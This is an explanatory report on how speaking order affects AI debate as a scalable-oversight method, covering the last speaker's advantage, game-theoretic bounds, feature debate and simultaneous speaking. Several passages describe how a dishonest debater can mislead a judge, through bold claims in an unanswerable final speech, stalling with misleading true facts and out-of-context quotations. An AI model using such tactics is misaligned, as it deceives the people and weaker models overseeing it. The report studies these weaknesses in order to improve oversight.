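# Speaking order in AI debate: the last speaker's advantage and simultaneous speaking as a remedy

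## What is an AI debate, and in what order do the debaters speak?

AI debate is a method of supervising AI systems in which two systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge decides which answer wins. The judge may be a human or an AI model weaker than the debaters. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that know more, or reason better, than their supervisors.

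In the 2018 version of AI debate, the debaters take turns, so one of them speaks last, having seen everything the other wrote, and the other cannot reply. Experimenters have since tried formats in which both write at the same time. The choice matters because the verdict should depend on the arguments, and a win that comes from speaking order is no evidence about which answer is right.

### Why two opposing cases might help a judge

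Developers often train AI systems on human judgement by having a person say whether a system's output is good. Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how well this works. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image. A person cannot perform others but can recognise when they go well, such as a robot doing a backflip. In the hardest cases, a person can neither produce the answer nor check it, because its flaws are too subtle to notice unaided. For these, Irving and colleagues suggest having a second system point out flaws in the answer and the first point out flaws in the criticism, until the dispute has narrowed to something the person can check. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language companion to their paper, compares the judge to a jury listening to expert witnesses. Jurors who could not work out the answer themselves may still be able to tell which expert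 has the better case.

In an AI debate, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making brief statements up to a limit, after which a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Each agent tries to maximise its own probability of winning, and the reward is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss.

The paper illustrates debate with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which is warmer. A judge who stopped here would choose Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The agents have followed one line of argument through a very large tree of possible arguments, without listing everything relevant to Alaska and Bali. If both are strong players, the outcome of that line is evidence about the whole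 tree.

Debate depends on the paper's claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim holds, an agent that lies gives its opponent an easy win, and both agents do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues say that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

Order enters even the most abstract form of the proposal. Replace the human judge with a fast checking procedure H, and let Alice make one statement x and Bob one reply y about a question q. Alice wants H to accept and Bob wants it to reject. Alice can force a win exactly when

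∃x ∀y H(q, x, y),

that is, when some statement x survives every possible reply y. Bob needs only one good reply to the particular x that Alice has already chosen. Longer debates add further alternations of "there exists" and "for all". With enough of them, and perfect play, a fast judge can settle any question in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The authors present this as an analogy and do not expect practical systems to reach that limit.

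The vacation debate ideally ends when one agent has nothing left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind. Experiments usually stop after a fixed number of speeches instead, so the last speech goes unanswered even if a good answer exists.

### The pixel game

Language models in 2018 were too weak for a proper test, so Irving and colleagues ran a small one with images. The debaters see a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of such images, but the judge does not. One debater argues for the true digit and the other for a false one. They take turns revealing one non-black pixel at a time until the judge has seen six, or four in a harder version. Neither debater can lie about a pixel, but the dishonest one can choose misleading pixels. In OpenAI's account, each pixel represents a point made in a discussion, and the full image represents information too large for a human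 to take in.

The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise digits from a few random pixels. It identified the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels and 48.2% of the time from four. When the pixels came from a debate, the honest player won 88.9% of games with six pixels and 85.2% with four. A search program, Monte Carlo tree search, played both sides, running 10,000 simulated continuations before each move with full access to the judge. The figures therefore approximate strong play by both sides rather than the habits of a particular trained model.

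Those headline numbers come from games in which the liar had to name its false digit before the first pixel. The experimenters played all nine possible lies for each image and gave the liar the win if any of them succeeded. They also ran a version without the commitment, in which any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, who could therefore change the lie as the pixels came in. Irving and colleagues report the honest player's wins separately for each order of play:

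| Pixels revealed | Liar names its digit in advance | Honest player wins when moving first | Honest player wins when moving second | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | yes | 87.4% | 90.4% | 3.0 points |
| 4 | yes | 83.8% | 86.7% | 2.9 points |
| 6 | no | 67.4% | 81.5% | 14.1 points |
| 4 | no | 51.0% | 68.4% | 17.4 points |

The honest player did better when it moved second in all four conditions. According to the paper, both versions of the game favour the second player because, if the first player had a winning strategy, the second could use it too by ignoring the previous move on each turn. The honest player gained about three points from moving second when the liar had to commit to one lie, and around five times as much when the liar did not.

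The totals of four and six are both even, so the player who moved second also revealed the last pixel. The experiment therefore cannot separate the benefit of seeing the opponent's move from the benefit of moving last.

### Win rate and judge accuracy

Two measures recur in this literature. A debater's win rate is the share of debates in which the judge picks that debater's answer. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, write it for N questions as

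ω₁ = (1/N) Σᵢ 1{J(qᵢ, aᵢ₁, aᵢ₂) = aᵢ₁},

where J is the judge's choice between the two answers to question qᵢ, and the bracket counts 1 when the judge chooses the answer that the first debater defended and 0 otherwise. A value of 0.5 means parity. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so the experimenters have the two debaters exchange answers and average the results.

Judge accuracy is the share of debates in which the judge picks the correct answer. Khan and colleagues measure it in debates between two copies of the same model, so that a difference in skill cannot decide the outcome. Their debaters argued over a comprehension question about a science-fiction story that they had read and the judges had not. Human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate against 60% without it, and language-model judges reached 76% against 48%. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker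 AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller gain for human judges on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Weaker language models acting as judges showed no comparable gain in most settings.

The second mover's advantage and the judge's accuracy can vary separately. In the pixel game, the second mover has a visible advantage, but the judge is still right most of the time. If the honest player takes each seat half the time, the second mover's overall win rate is 50% plus half the difference in the table's last column. This is between 51% and 52% when the liar must commit, and roughly 57% and 59% when it need not. Accuracy over the same games is the average of the honest player's win rates in the two seats, which for six pixels is 88.9% with commitment and about 74% without.

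### Two schedules

In a text debate, each debater gives one speech per round. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) uses three rounds by default and describes two speaking orders. In a sequential debate, the second debater reads the first debater's speech from the same round before replying. In a simultaneous debate, both debaters write after seeing only the speeches from earlier rounds. In either format, they know the question and the two answers from the start. This report calls the debaters Alice and Bob, numbers their speeches A1 to A3 and B1 to B3, and has Alice speak first in sequential debates.

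| Speech | Seen beforehand in a sequential debate | Seen beforehand in a simultaneous debate |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | no speeches | no speeches |
| B1 | A1 | no speeches |
| A2 | A1, B1 | A1, B1 |
| B2 | A1, B1, A2 | A1, B1 |
| A3 | A1, B1, A2, B2 | A1, B1, A2, B2 |
| B3 | A1, B1, A2, B2, A3 | A1, B1, A2, B2 |

Only Bob's position differs between the two formats. In the sequential debate, Bob can reply to all three of Alice's speeches, but Alice can reply to only two of Bob's because B3 ends the debate. In the simultaneous debate, each debater can reply to two of the other's speeches, and both A3 and B3 go unanswered. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran both formats with three turns per debater in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They describe the sequential format as giving the second speaker an extra opportunity to attack as well as the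 final word.

Researchers who choose the simultaneous schedule often do so for this reason. Carro's team used it in their 2026 experiments to avoid a bias towards the second speaker. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) has models argue policy motions over three rounds and hides the opponent's current speech from each debater, citing fairness and equal information.

Some formats mix simultaneous and sequential speaking. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), human debaters wrote their opening statements simultaneously. Then the judge, debater A and debater B took turns until the judge chose to stop. The judge saw the debaters' latest speeches only after both had submitted them, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write and the delay could have revealed who they were.

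### Three things that "order" can mean

"Order" in a debate can mean three things. The writing order determines how much of the opponent's case a debater has seen before each speech. The final speech is the one the opponent has no turn left to answer. The reading order is the sequence in which the judge reads the two sides. In an ordinary sequential debate, the second debater, Bob, is last in all three senses. He writes after Alice in every round, gives the final speech, and comes last in the transcript. If Bob wins more than half of the debates, we can't tell from that result alone which of the three is responsible.

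Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a language model on mathematics problems through debate, with a weaker model as judge. In their AB format, Alice writes a solution, Bob writes a critique, and the judge decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. Bob therefore both writes second and speaks last. The ABA format separates these two positions by adding a rebuttal by Alice, so she speaks both first and last, while Bob still sees her whole solution before criticising it.

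In the same experiments, an advantage from speaking position could affect training as well as individual verdicts. The judge votes eight times on each exchange. Alice's reward r is the share of votes in her favour and Bob's is 1 − r, so six votes for Alice give her 0.75 and Bob 0.25. If the final speech attracted votes regardless of its content, those votes would raise the speaker's reward, and training would reinforce whatever the speaker happened to say.

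The judge may also read the speeches in a different order from the one in which they were written. In the simultaneous debates that Kenton's team ran in 2024, Alice's text always came before Bob's in the transcript, although neither had seen the other's speech for that round. Khan and colleagues had each simultaneous debate judged twice, once in the original order and once with the debaters' positions swapped. Carro and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper that this swap would not work in a sequential debate, because the judge would read Bob's reply before the speech it responds to. Position can also favour the side that speaks first. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges picked the true side 63% of the time when it spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

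All three treat the debaters differently, but that alone does not make any of them unfair. A critic who has read the whole solution may win by finding the line where it goes wrong, which is the help the judge needs. But the same critic may also win with a false objection that the solver has no turn left to correct. The question is which of the three gives one side an advantage that it has not earned by argument.

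## Why does speaking last help?

In a three-round sequential debate, Bob, who speaks second, can answer three of Alice's speeches, while she can answer only two of his. He can fit his speech in each round to what Alice has just argued. She also can't reply to his final speech, so the judge has to find any flaw in it without her help. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, call the second debater's advantage "unjustified".

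A debater can also return to a point in a later round, which widens the gap. Bob has three chances to answer A1, two to answer A2 and one to answer A3, for a total of six. Alice has two chances to answer B1 and one to answer B2, for a total of three. Over n rounds, Bob has n(n + 1)/2 chances and Alice has n(n − 1)/2. The ratio is two to one in three rounds but only eleven to nine in ten, so a longer debate shrinks Bob's relative lead, although Alice still cannot answer his last speech.

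Changing the schedule can remove either the last word or the informed reply and leave Bob the other advantage. If Bob had to submit B3 before reading A3, he would still have the last word but could not respond to Alice's final speech. If he read A3 before writing B3 and Alice then had another turn, he could respond to A3 but would lose the last word. The ABA format works the second way, since Alice rebuts Bob's critique of her solution.

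### Choosing after the opponent has chosen

Game theory gives a general reason why it helps to choose second. Suppose each side makes a single argument. The debater defending answer X picks an argument x to make the judge's final belief in X as high as possible, and its opponent picks an argument y to make that belief as low as possible. Let f(x, y) be the judge's belief in X after hearing x and y.

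If X's side speaks first, it must expect the most damaging reply to whatever it chooses. The best it can secure is the highest of these worst cases, max_x min_y f(x, y). If it speaks second, it can pick the best answer to an argument it has already heard, and the opponent chooses with that in mind. The result is min_y max_x f(x, y). The max-min inequality relates the two:

max_x min_y f(x, y) ≤ min_y max_x f(x, y).

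X's side therefore never ends up with a lower belief by speaking second. Speaking second never hurts the opponent either, who wants a low belief and gets the smaller of the two when X's side goes first.

The University of Michigan's *Minimax theorems*, a course note from 2025, gives a short proof. In the notation used here, let g(x) = min_y f(x, y), the worst result that argument x can get. Then g(x) ≤ f(x, y) for every x and y. Taking the maximum over x on both sides gives max_x g(x) ≤ max_x f(x, y) for every y. This includes the y that minimizes the right-hand side, so max_x min_y f(x, y) ≤ min_y max_x f(x, y). The proof works for any f, so it applies to both careful and gullible judges.

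An example with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be. X's side can argue A or B, the opponent can argue a or b, and each cell gives the judge's final belief in X.

| | Opponent argues a | Opponent argues b |
|---|---|---|
| X's side argues A | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| X's side argues B | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Suppose X's side speaks first. If it argues A, the opponent replies with b and the belief ends at 0.3. If it argues B, the opponent replies with a and the belief ends at 0.2. So it does best to argue A.

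Now suppose the opponent speaks first. If the opponent argues a, X's side answers with A and gets 0.8. If the opponent argues b, X's side answers with B and gets 0.7. The opponent prefers the lower figure and argues b, so the belief ends at 0.7.

A judge who picks X whenever the belief exceeds 0.5 would reject X in one order and accept it in the other, even though the available arguments and the judge's response to each pair are the same. The order matters because A is better against a and B against b, and the first speaker has to choose before hearing the reply. Tossing a coin between A and B would not help, since the opponent hears the chosen argument before replying. Randomising can help when both sides write at once, which is part of the case for simultaneous debate.

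The yes-or-no version of the inequality appeared in the formula ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) for a debate with one statement and one reply. If Alice has a statement that survives every possible reply, then for each reply there is some statement that survives it. The reverse does not follow, because Alice may be able to meet each of Bob's objections once she has heard it and still have no single opening statement that meets them all.

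Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, extend the comparison to debates with many rounds and conclude that "the second debater always has an edge". Working backwards from the last round shows why. Whatever happened earlier, a debater does at least as well by going second in that round. The same comparison then applies to each earlier round, provided that each side has the same arguments to choose from in either order. But it shows only that going second is at least as good as going first, so the edge may be zero.

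### When order makes no difference

The last speaker's advantage disappears if each argument shifts the judge's belief by a fixed amount, regardless of what the other side argues. Suppose the belief in the example starts at 0.5. Argument A adds 0.2 and B adds 0.1, while argument a subtracts 0.1 and b subtracts 0.2. X's side should then always argue A, and the opponent should always argue b, so the belief ends at 0.5 in either order. Hearing the other side first doesn't help, because it wouldn't change what either debater argues.

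Suppose f(x, y) = c + r(x) − s(y), where c is the starting belief, r(x) is the amount x adds and s(y) is the amount y takes away. Then both sides of the max-min inequality equal c + max r − max s.

Real probabilities cannot rise above 1, so fixed steps of this kind cannot continue forever. Kovařík and Carey avoid the problem by using log-odds. A probability p has log-odds log(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value. They give a piece of evidence e the weight

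log [P(e | X is true) / P(e | X is false)].

A positive weight favours X and a negative weight counts against it. If the pieces of evidence are independent given whether X is true, a judge following Bayes' rule adds their weights to the starting log-odds. Each debater then presents the strongest evidence for its side. After N arguments each, the judge's log-odds equal the starting value, plus the total strength of the N best arguments for X, minus that of the N best against it, regardless of who went first.

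Kovařík and Carey suggest that weighing a car's pros and cons comes reasonably close to this, and that interpreting questionnaires from separate respondents comes even closer. A feature that counts in a car's favour usually still does after someone mentions the price.

The strength of a rebuttal depends on what the other debater has already argued. In the vacation debate, Bob's point that an expedited passport takes two weeks does almost nothing for his case until Alice objects that the passport will not arrive in time. After that, it may decide the debate.

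Speaking last helps only if the opponent's argument changes which reply is best. Arguments can interact without doing this. Suppose that X's side finds a better version of A, which b hardly weakens, so that the 0.3 in the table becomes 0.75. The arguments still interact, since A beats B by 0.6 against a and by only 0.05 against b. But A is now the better choice against both, so the belief ends at 0.75 whoever speaks first. A and b form what the University of Michigan note calls a saddle point, a pair of choices that neither side would change after seeing the other's. In a table like this one, speaking order makes no difference exactly when such a pair exists.

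This makes the last speaker's advantage hard to separate from the purpose of debate. Debate relies on one debater exposing flaws in the other's claim, and a rebuttal has force only against the claim it answers. If all arguments were additive, debaters would have nothing to rebut, and the judge could learn as much from two lists of arguments written independently.

Kovařík and Carey also construct a case at the opposite extreme from additive evidence. They use feature debate, a mathematical model in which each argument truthfully reveals one feature of the world. Each feature is either 0 or 1, and the question is whether a certain set contains an odd number of 1s. The judge expects nearly all the features to be 0, but all of them are 1. Each time a debater reveals a feature from the set, the number of 1s revealed so far switches between even and odd, and the judge switches answers. The judge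 is confident in the new answer until the next revelation, because the judge expects no more 1s.

As long as the set still holds an unrevealed feature, the last speaker in such a debate decides the judge's final answer, even though both debaters have told only the truth. That speaker can reveal another feature from the set to flip the answer, or reveal something irrelevant to leave it unchanged.

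### What a final speech can get away with

In the two-by-two example, the second speaker hears the other argument and faces no reply, so the 0.4 gap combines both advantages. Facing no reply also affects which claims are worth making.

Kovařík and Carey leave lies out of their model, reasoning that a debater would avoid a lie if its opponent could point it out and the judge could then test and punish it. But the opponent cannot reply to the final speech, and Kovařík and Carey write that a debater that knows this "can get away with making much bolder claims".

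The incentive is easy to see with some more invented numbers. Suppose an exaggerated claim raises the judge's belief by 20 percentage points if it stands and lowers it by 40 if someone exposes it. With a chance q of exposure, the claim pays on average when

20(1 − q) > 40q,

that is, when q is below one third. If the opponent would expose it half the time, making the claim early in the debate costs 10 points on average. In the final speech, only the judge can catch it. If the judge does so one time in ten, the same claim gains 14 points on average. The debater has become no more skilful and the claim no more plausible.

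How much bolder the last speaker can safely be therefore depends on what the judge can check without the opponent's help. In the reading tasks of Kenton and colleagues, the debaters quote from an article that the judge cannot see, and a software tool verifies that each quoted passage appears in it. The tool checks every speech, so an invented quotation is risky even in the last one. A genuine quotation that misleads out of context is safer, because only someone who has read the article could explain the problem.

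Even a true statement can mislead the judge if it comes too late for a reply. Kovařík and Carey describe a question with a hidden "unlikely problem" and an "equally unlikely fix". Until one of them is mentioned, the pair doesn't affect what the judge expects. When the dishonest debater reveals the problem, the judge's belief in the true answer falls to zero, and the honest debater has to use a turn to reveal the fix. Kovařík and Carey present this as a way to stall, since it uses up the honest debater's turns. It does more harm in the last speech, because the honest debater can't reply. In the same way, if the vacation debate ended with Alice's true remark about the passport, the judge would send the traveller to Alaska.

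### What can favour the first speaker

The max-min inequality applies only if the judge's belief depends on which arguments the debaters make, not on the order in which the judge hears them. The second speaker must also respond as well as it can, which includes ignoring the first speech if that would be best. If either condition fails, the first speaker may have the advantage. In a footnote, Kovařík and Carey name anchoring and framing as possible sources of a first-mover advantage in realistic debates.

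Anchoring is people's tendency to keep an estimate close to a number they saw earlier. Framing is the way presentation changes how people see the same facts. The first speaker can use both, and can also set the terms of the dispute by treating one consideration as decisive. If Alice opens by discussing only cost, Bob can argue about cost or use part of his speech to explain why something else matters more. Carro and colleagues told their debaters to keep each turn to about 200 words, and at that length a reply leaves Bob less room for his own case. He could ignore Alice's point, but a judge may take silence as a concession. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* reports a bias towards the first speaker among human judges.

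Criminal trials offer a close parallel. In Germany, the prosecution demands a sentence before the defence recommends one, and *The last word in court* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2005) found that this order can put the defence at a disadvantage even though it speaks later. The defence's recommendation shifted towards the prosecution's demand and so failed to counterbalance it. Part of the prosecutor's influence on the judge's decision came through the defence's recommendation. In this case, hearing the opponent first did harm because the defence could not set aside what it had heard.

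*Combined Anchoring* (Imhoff and Nickolaus, 2021) tested whether the order of the prosecution's and defence's sentencing demands affects the sentence given. In the study, 475 German law students read a manslaughter case file with demands from both sides, and each chose a sentence. When the prosecution asked for 153 months and the defence for 75, the average sentence was 102.9 months with the prosecution first and 102.6 with the defence first. Both demands influenced the sentences, but their order had no detectable effect.

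This is good evidence that the first speaker has no large advantage with the person deciding, at least when the demands are written and can be reread. It does not test the drift that Englich and her co-authors found in the defence, because the experimenters fixed both demands in advance.

Imhoff and Nickolaus point out that a defence lawyer can choose a figure to counter the prosecution's. When the prosecution spoke first and asked for 153 months, cutting the defence's demand from 75 months to 27 reduced the average sentence from 102.9 months to 84.7. But the same cut worked almost as well when the defence spoke first, reducing the average from 102.6 months to 85.8. The demands behaved roughly like additive arguments, and a defence lawyer would not have needed to hear the prosecution's figure to know that a lower demand would help.

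Speaking last can both help and hurt a debater in the same debate. If Bob wins half the time when he speaks second, speaking second may have had no effect, or he may have gained as much from his extra reply as he lost to Alice's framing.

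## Does an advantage for the last speaker mean the judge is being misled?

If a yes-or-no verdict changes when the debaters swap turns, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. In feature debate, Kovařík and Carey's mathematical model, the gap between the outcomes under the two speaking orders sets a minimum for how wrong the debate can turn out. A large last-mover advantage is therefore a warning about accuracy as well as fairness, but a small one doesn't prove the judge is accurate, because the judge can be badly wrong even when order makes no difference.

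### How feature debate works

A world in this model is an endless list of features, w = (w₁, w₂, w₃, …), each a number from 0 to 1. The debaters argue about f(w), a quantity between 0 and 1 that depends on the features. For a yes-or-no question, f(w) is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The pixel game inspired the model, with pixels as the features. A debate of N rounds runs as follows:

1. Chance selects a world from a probability distribution. Both debaters see the whole world, while the judge knows only the distribution.
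2. The debaters choose their answers, a₁ and a₂, at the same time. An answer can be any number from 0 to 1.
3. A random draw decides who speaks first. The debaters then alternate, and each speech reveals the true value of one new feature.
4. After 2N speeches, the judge forms a final belief b. This is the posterior mean, the average of f over all worlds that match the revealed features, weighted by their probability.
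5. Debater 1 receives the payoff u₁ = |b − a₂| − |b − a₁|, and debater 2 receives −u₁.

A debater's payoff is higher when the judge's final belief is close to its own answer and far from its opponent's. The answer of the debater with the higher payoff becomes the outcome of the debate, and the error is the distance between that answer and f(w).

### What the second speaker gains

The debater with the higher answer tries to raise the judge's belief, and the other tries to lower it. Assuming both play optimally, let ℓ be the final belief when the debater trying to raise it speaks first, and h the final belief when that debater speaks second. By the max-min inequality, ℓ ≤ h.

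Suppose ℓ = 0.3 and h = 0.7. The payoff rule gives these results:

| Answers | Second speaker's answer | Final belief | Second speaker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 − 0 = 0.4 |
| 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 |
| 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 |

By the paper's Corollary 11, when both answers lie between 0.3 and 0.7, the second speaker gains exactly the distance between them, whichever answer it defends. The first speaker loses the same amount.

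The last two rows show why a debater should not answer outside the interval. The debater who answers 0.8 earns nothing when it speaks second and loses 0.2 when it speaks first, so it averages −0.1, while its opponent, who stays inside the interval, averages +0.1. (The formula in the paper's proof puts the average loss at 0.05, half of what the payoff rule gives, but the conclusion is the same.) If both debaters stay inside the interval, each averages zero over the two orders. Lemma 8 states that, in general, the optimal answers are exactly those from ℓ to h.

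The lemma depends on the random draw in step 3. In a footnote, Kovařík and Carey consider the case where everyone knows the speaking order in advance. The second speaker then does best by tossing a coin to choose between the two extremes, 0.3 and 0.7. The first speaker can do no better than to answer 0.5 or randomise around it within the interval. If the first speaker answers 0.5, the second speaker earns 0.2 every time and its extreme answer becomes the outcome of the debate, which is off by 0.2 if the truth is 0.5.

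### From an order effect to an error

The same interval limits how accurate the debate can be. Both ℓ and h are optimal answers, so either can become the outcome. The truth can't be close to both if they are far apart. Their distances from f(w) must add up to at least h − ℓ, and so the larger distance is at least half of that:

worst-case error = max(|ℓ − f(w)|, |h − f(w)|) ≥ (h − ℓ)/2.

The error is exactly half the width when the truth is the midpoint, (ℓ + h)/2. The paper prints a minus sign instead of the plus. In the example, the minus sign would put the truth at −0.2, which is impossible because it is below 0. The correct midpoint is 0.5, which is 0.2 from each end.

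The bound describes the worst outcome that optimal debaters can produce, so a particular debate may do better. If the truth is 0.5 and both debaters happen to answer 0.5, there is no error, but the payoffs don't favour that answer over 0.3 or 0.7.

For yes-or-no questions, the same reasoning gives a stronger bound, because the truth is either 0 or 1 and so cannot lie strictly between ℓ and h. If the truth is 0, h is wrong by at least h − ℓ, and if the truth is 1, ℓ is wrong by at least that much. The worst-case error is therefore at least the full width of the interval, which is 0.4 in the example.

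Experimenters usually assign opposing answers instead of letting debaters choose numbers. Suppose one debater must defend 1 and the other 0. The payoff for defending 1 is b − (1 − b), or 2b − 1. With ℓ = 0.3 and h = 0.7, the debater defending 1 gets −0.4 when it speaks first and 0.4 when it speaks second. The difference of 0.8 is twice the width of the interval, so if both debaters play optimally, experimenters could measure the width by running the debate in both orders.

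Kovařík and Carey propose this comparison as a practical check. If reversing the order changes the payoffs significantly, they write, "our debate is probably far from truth-promoting." They are less worried about the unfairness, since a designer can randomise the order or have both debaters speak at once. Randomising makes the debate fair by giving each debater an average payoff of zero, but it doesn't change ℓ or h, so the judge is no more accurate.

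### When one missing feature can reverse the answer

The test can turn out differently for the odd-or-even question from the previous section, which logicians call exclusive-or. The answer is 1 if an odd number of the relevant features equal 1, and 0 if an even number do. If there are five relevant features and all equal 1, the true answer is 1. The debate has two rounds, and its four speeches cannot reveal all five features.

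Two judges watch this debate with different expectations. One thinks each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The other thinks each has only a 1% chance of being 1. With m features still hidden, the second judge puts the chance that an even number of them are 1s at (1 + 0.98ᵐ)/2. The two judges' beliefs that the answer is 1 are:

| Relevant features revealed | Judge who expects 0s and 1s equally | Judge who expects 0s |
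|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each relevant revelation sharply changes the estimate of the judge who expects 0s, so the last speaker can choose the answer. Working backwards through the four speeches gives ℓ ≈ 0.03 when the side arguing for 0 speaks last and h ≈ 0.96 when the other side does, so the order effect covers almost the whole scale. The judge misses the truth by 0.97 in the first case and gets the right answer in the second only because of the speaking order.

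The judge who expects 0s and 1s equally often stays at 0.5 whatever the debaters do, because one hidden feature is enough to make both answers equally likely. ℓ and h are then both 0.5, so the order effect is zero, but the error is 0.5.

It would be odd to say that this judge has been misled, because the judge started at 0.5, learned nothing useful and still has no preference. Kovařík and Carey measure error as the distance between the outcome and the truth, so by their measure the debate failed. If error is instead measured by how far the judge moved from the starting belief, the debate did no harm. A user who would act on whatever answer wins needs Kovařík and Carey's measure, while a user deciding whether the debate was worth running may prefer the other.

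Judges would also swing like this less often than the example may suggest. If each feature really has a 1% chance of being 1, a world with five 1s comes up once in ten billion draws. In about 95% of worlds all five are 0, and the judge ends near 0.03 in either order, close to the true answer of 0. So a well-informed judge would almost never face this problem. But Kovařík and Carey warn that it could become common with a biased judge. A judge who wrongly expects 0s in a world full of 1s would keep being surprised and siding with the latest speaker.

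### How many rounds are enough?

Longer debates can remove the problem. By Proposition 9, an N-round debate promotes the truth if the answer depends on at most N features. Either debater can then reveal every relevant feature without the opponent's help, so both ℓ and h equal the true answer. In the example, five rounds would be enough. With four rounds and the judge who expects 0s and 1s equally, the dishonest debater could reveal only irrelevant features and leave the fifth relevant one hidden.

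Proposition 10 shows that the error can be large even when a debate is only one round too short. If the answer depends on N + 1 features, the error can be 1, the largest possible, in the worst world and 0.5 on average. The average figure comes from the exclusive-or example. For the worst case, Kovařík and Carey ask whether N + 1 features, each of which could be any number from 0 to 1, are all exactly 1. The judge considers that essentially impossible and believes the answer is 0 until the last feature is revealed. In a world where every feature is 1, the honest debater can reveal only N of them and the opponent reveals none, so the judge ends at 0 when the truth is 1. This happens in either speaking order, so reversing the order would not reveal the error.

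The requirement is less severe when some features matter far more than others. Kovařík and Carey consider questions in which each successive feature can change the answer by at most half as much as the one before. Debaters can then bring the judge close to the truth long before revealing every feature. As the judge's possible error shrinks, ℓ and h must both approach the truth, so the order effect shrinks too.

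But few questions come with a short list of relevant facts, and feature debate doesn't let debaters use a common way to shorten an argument, which is to make a claim about many features at once and have the opponent challenge it. Suppose two debaters who can make such claims disagree about whether 1,024 features contain an odd number of 1s. Each says whether the number of 1s in each half is odd or even. Since they disagree about the total, they must disagree about at least one half, and they repeat the process for that half. After ten halvings they disagree about a single feature, which the judge can check. Kovařík and Carey themselves say that high-level claims of this kind seem critical to the success of debate.

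*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves a general limit on how much the judge needs to read. Alice writes out every step of a computation, and Bob points to one step that he claims does not follow from its inputs. The judge checks only that step. If the computation uses s logic gates, the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits of the exchange. An exclusive-or needs about four gates per feature, so for a question with a million features the judge would read at most about 25 bits. Bob speaks last, but he can only name a step, and the judge rejects a false accusation after checking it.

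The method assumes that Bob can find Alice's mistake, however well she has hidden it. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, address the case where he can't. In their protocol, Alice splits her claim into smaller claims and says which are true. Bob then picks one at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of her argument, and the debate continues on that claim until a human can judge it.

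Whether this works depends on how many errors it takes to overturn the conclusion. Suppose Alice claims that a majority of 99 published papers support some assumption. If she says 66 do and the majority claim is false, at least 17 of the 66 must be mislabelled, so checking one at random catches her about a quarter of the time. If she says only 50 do, a single mislabelled paper could make the majority claim false, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it.

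Li and colleagues therefore let Bob win outright by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to errors in individual claims. An exclusive-or is maximally sensitive because any single error reverses it. If one of K smaller claims is wrong, checking one at random finds the error with probability only 1/K. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can substantially reduce the number of checks needed if it treats human judgement as a black box to query. Reversing the speaking order can reveal a fragile debate after it has happened, while under their rule a debater who relies on a fragile argument loses before the judge has to weigh it.

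### A debate can pass the test and still be wrong

When the pieces of evidence on a question are independent, their weights add up, so speaking order makes no difference. But the judge hears only the evidence that fits into the debate, and can still be misled. These questions show most clearly why a last-speaker advantage is a weak test of whether the judge is being misled, because they seem so well suited to debate.

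Suppose the judge starts at even odds on whether X is true. Three pieces of evidence each raise the log-odds of X by 1, and ten others each lower them by 0.5. In a three-round debate, X's side presents all three of its pieces and the other side presents three of its ten. The final log-odds are 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, so the judge believes X with a probability of 82%. With all thirteen pieces, the log-odds would be 3 − 5 = −2, and the probability would be 12%.

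Reversing the order would not change the 82%, because ℓ and h are equal and Lemma 8 therefore leaves both debaters only that one optimal answer. An observer would see two opponents agree and a judge update correctly on everything said. The mistake comes entirely from the seven pieces of evidence that nobody had time to mention.

Kovařík and Carey offer another way to estimate the error. If debaters present their strongest evidence first, the unspoken arguments can be no stronger than the last ones heard. Suppose K pieces of evidence exist, the debaters have presented 2N of them, and the stronger of the two final arguments has weight s. Then the judge's log-odds can be off by at most s(K − 2N). In the example this bound is 1 × 7 = 7, which is twice the actual error of 3.5 and too loose to be much use. If the final arguments had weights of only 0.01, the bound would be 0.07, and the judge could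 safely stop. The judge needs some idea of how much evidence remains to use this bound, but not to use the order test.

### From the model to real debates

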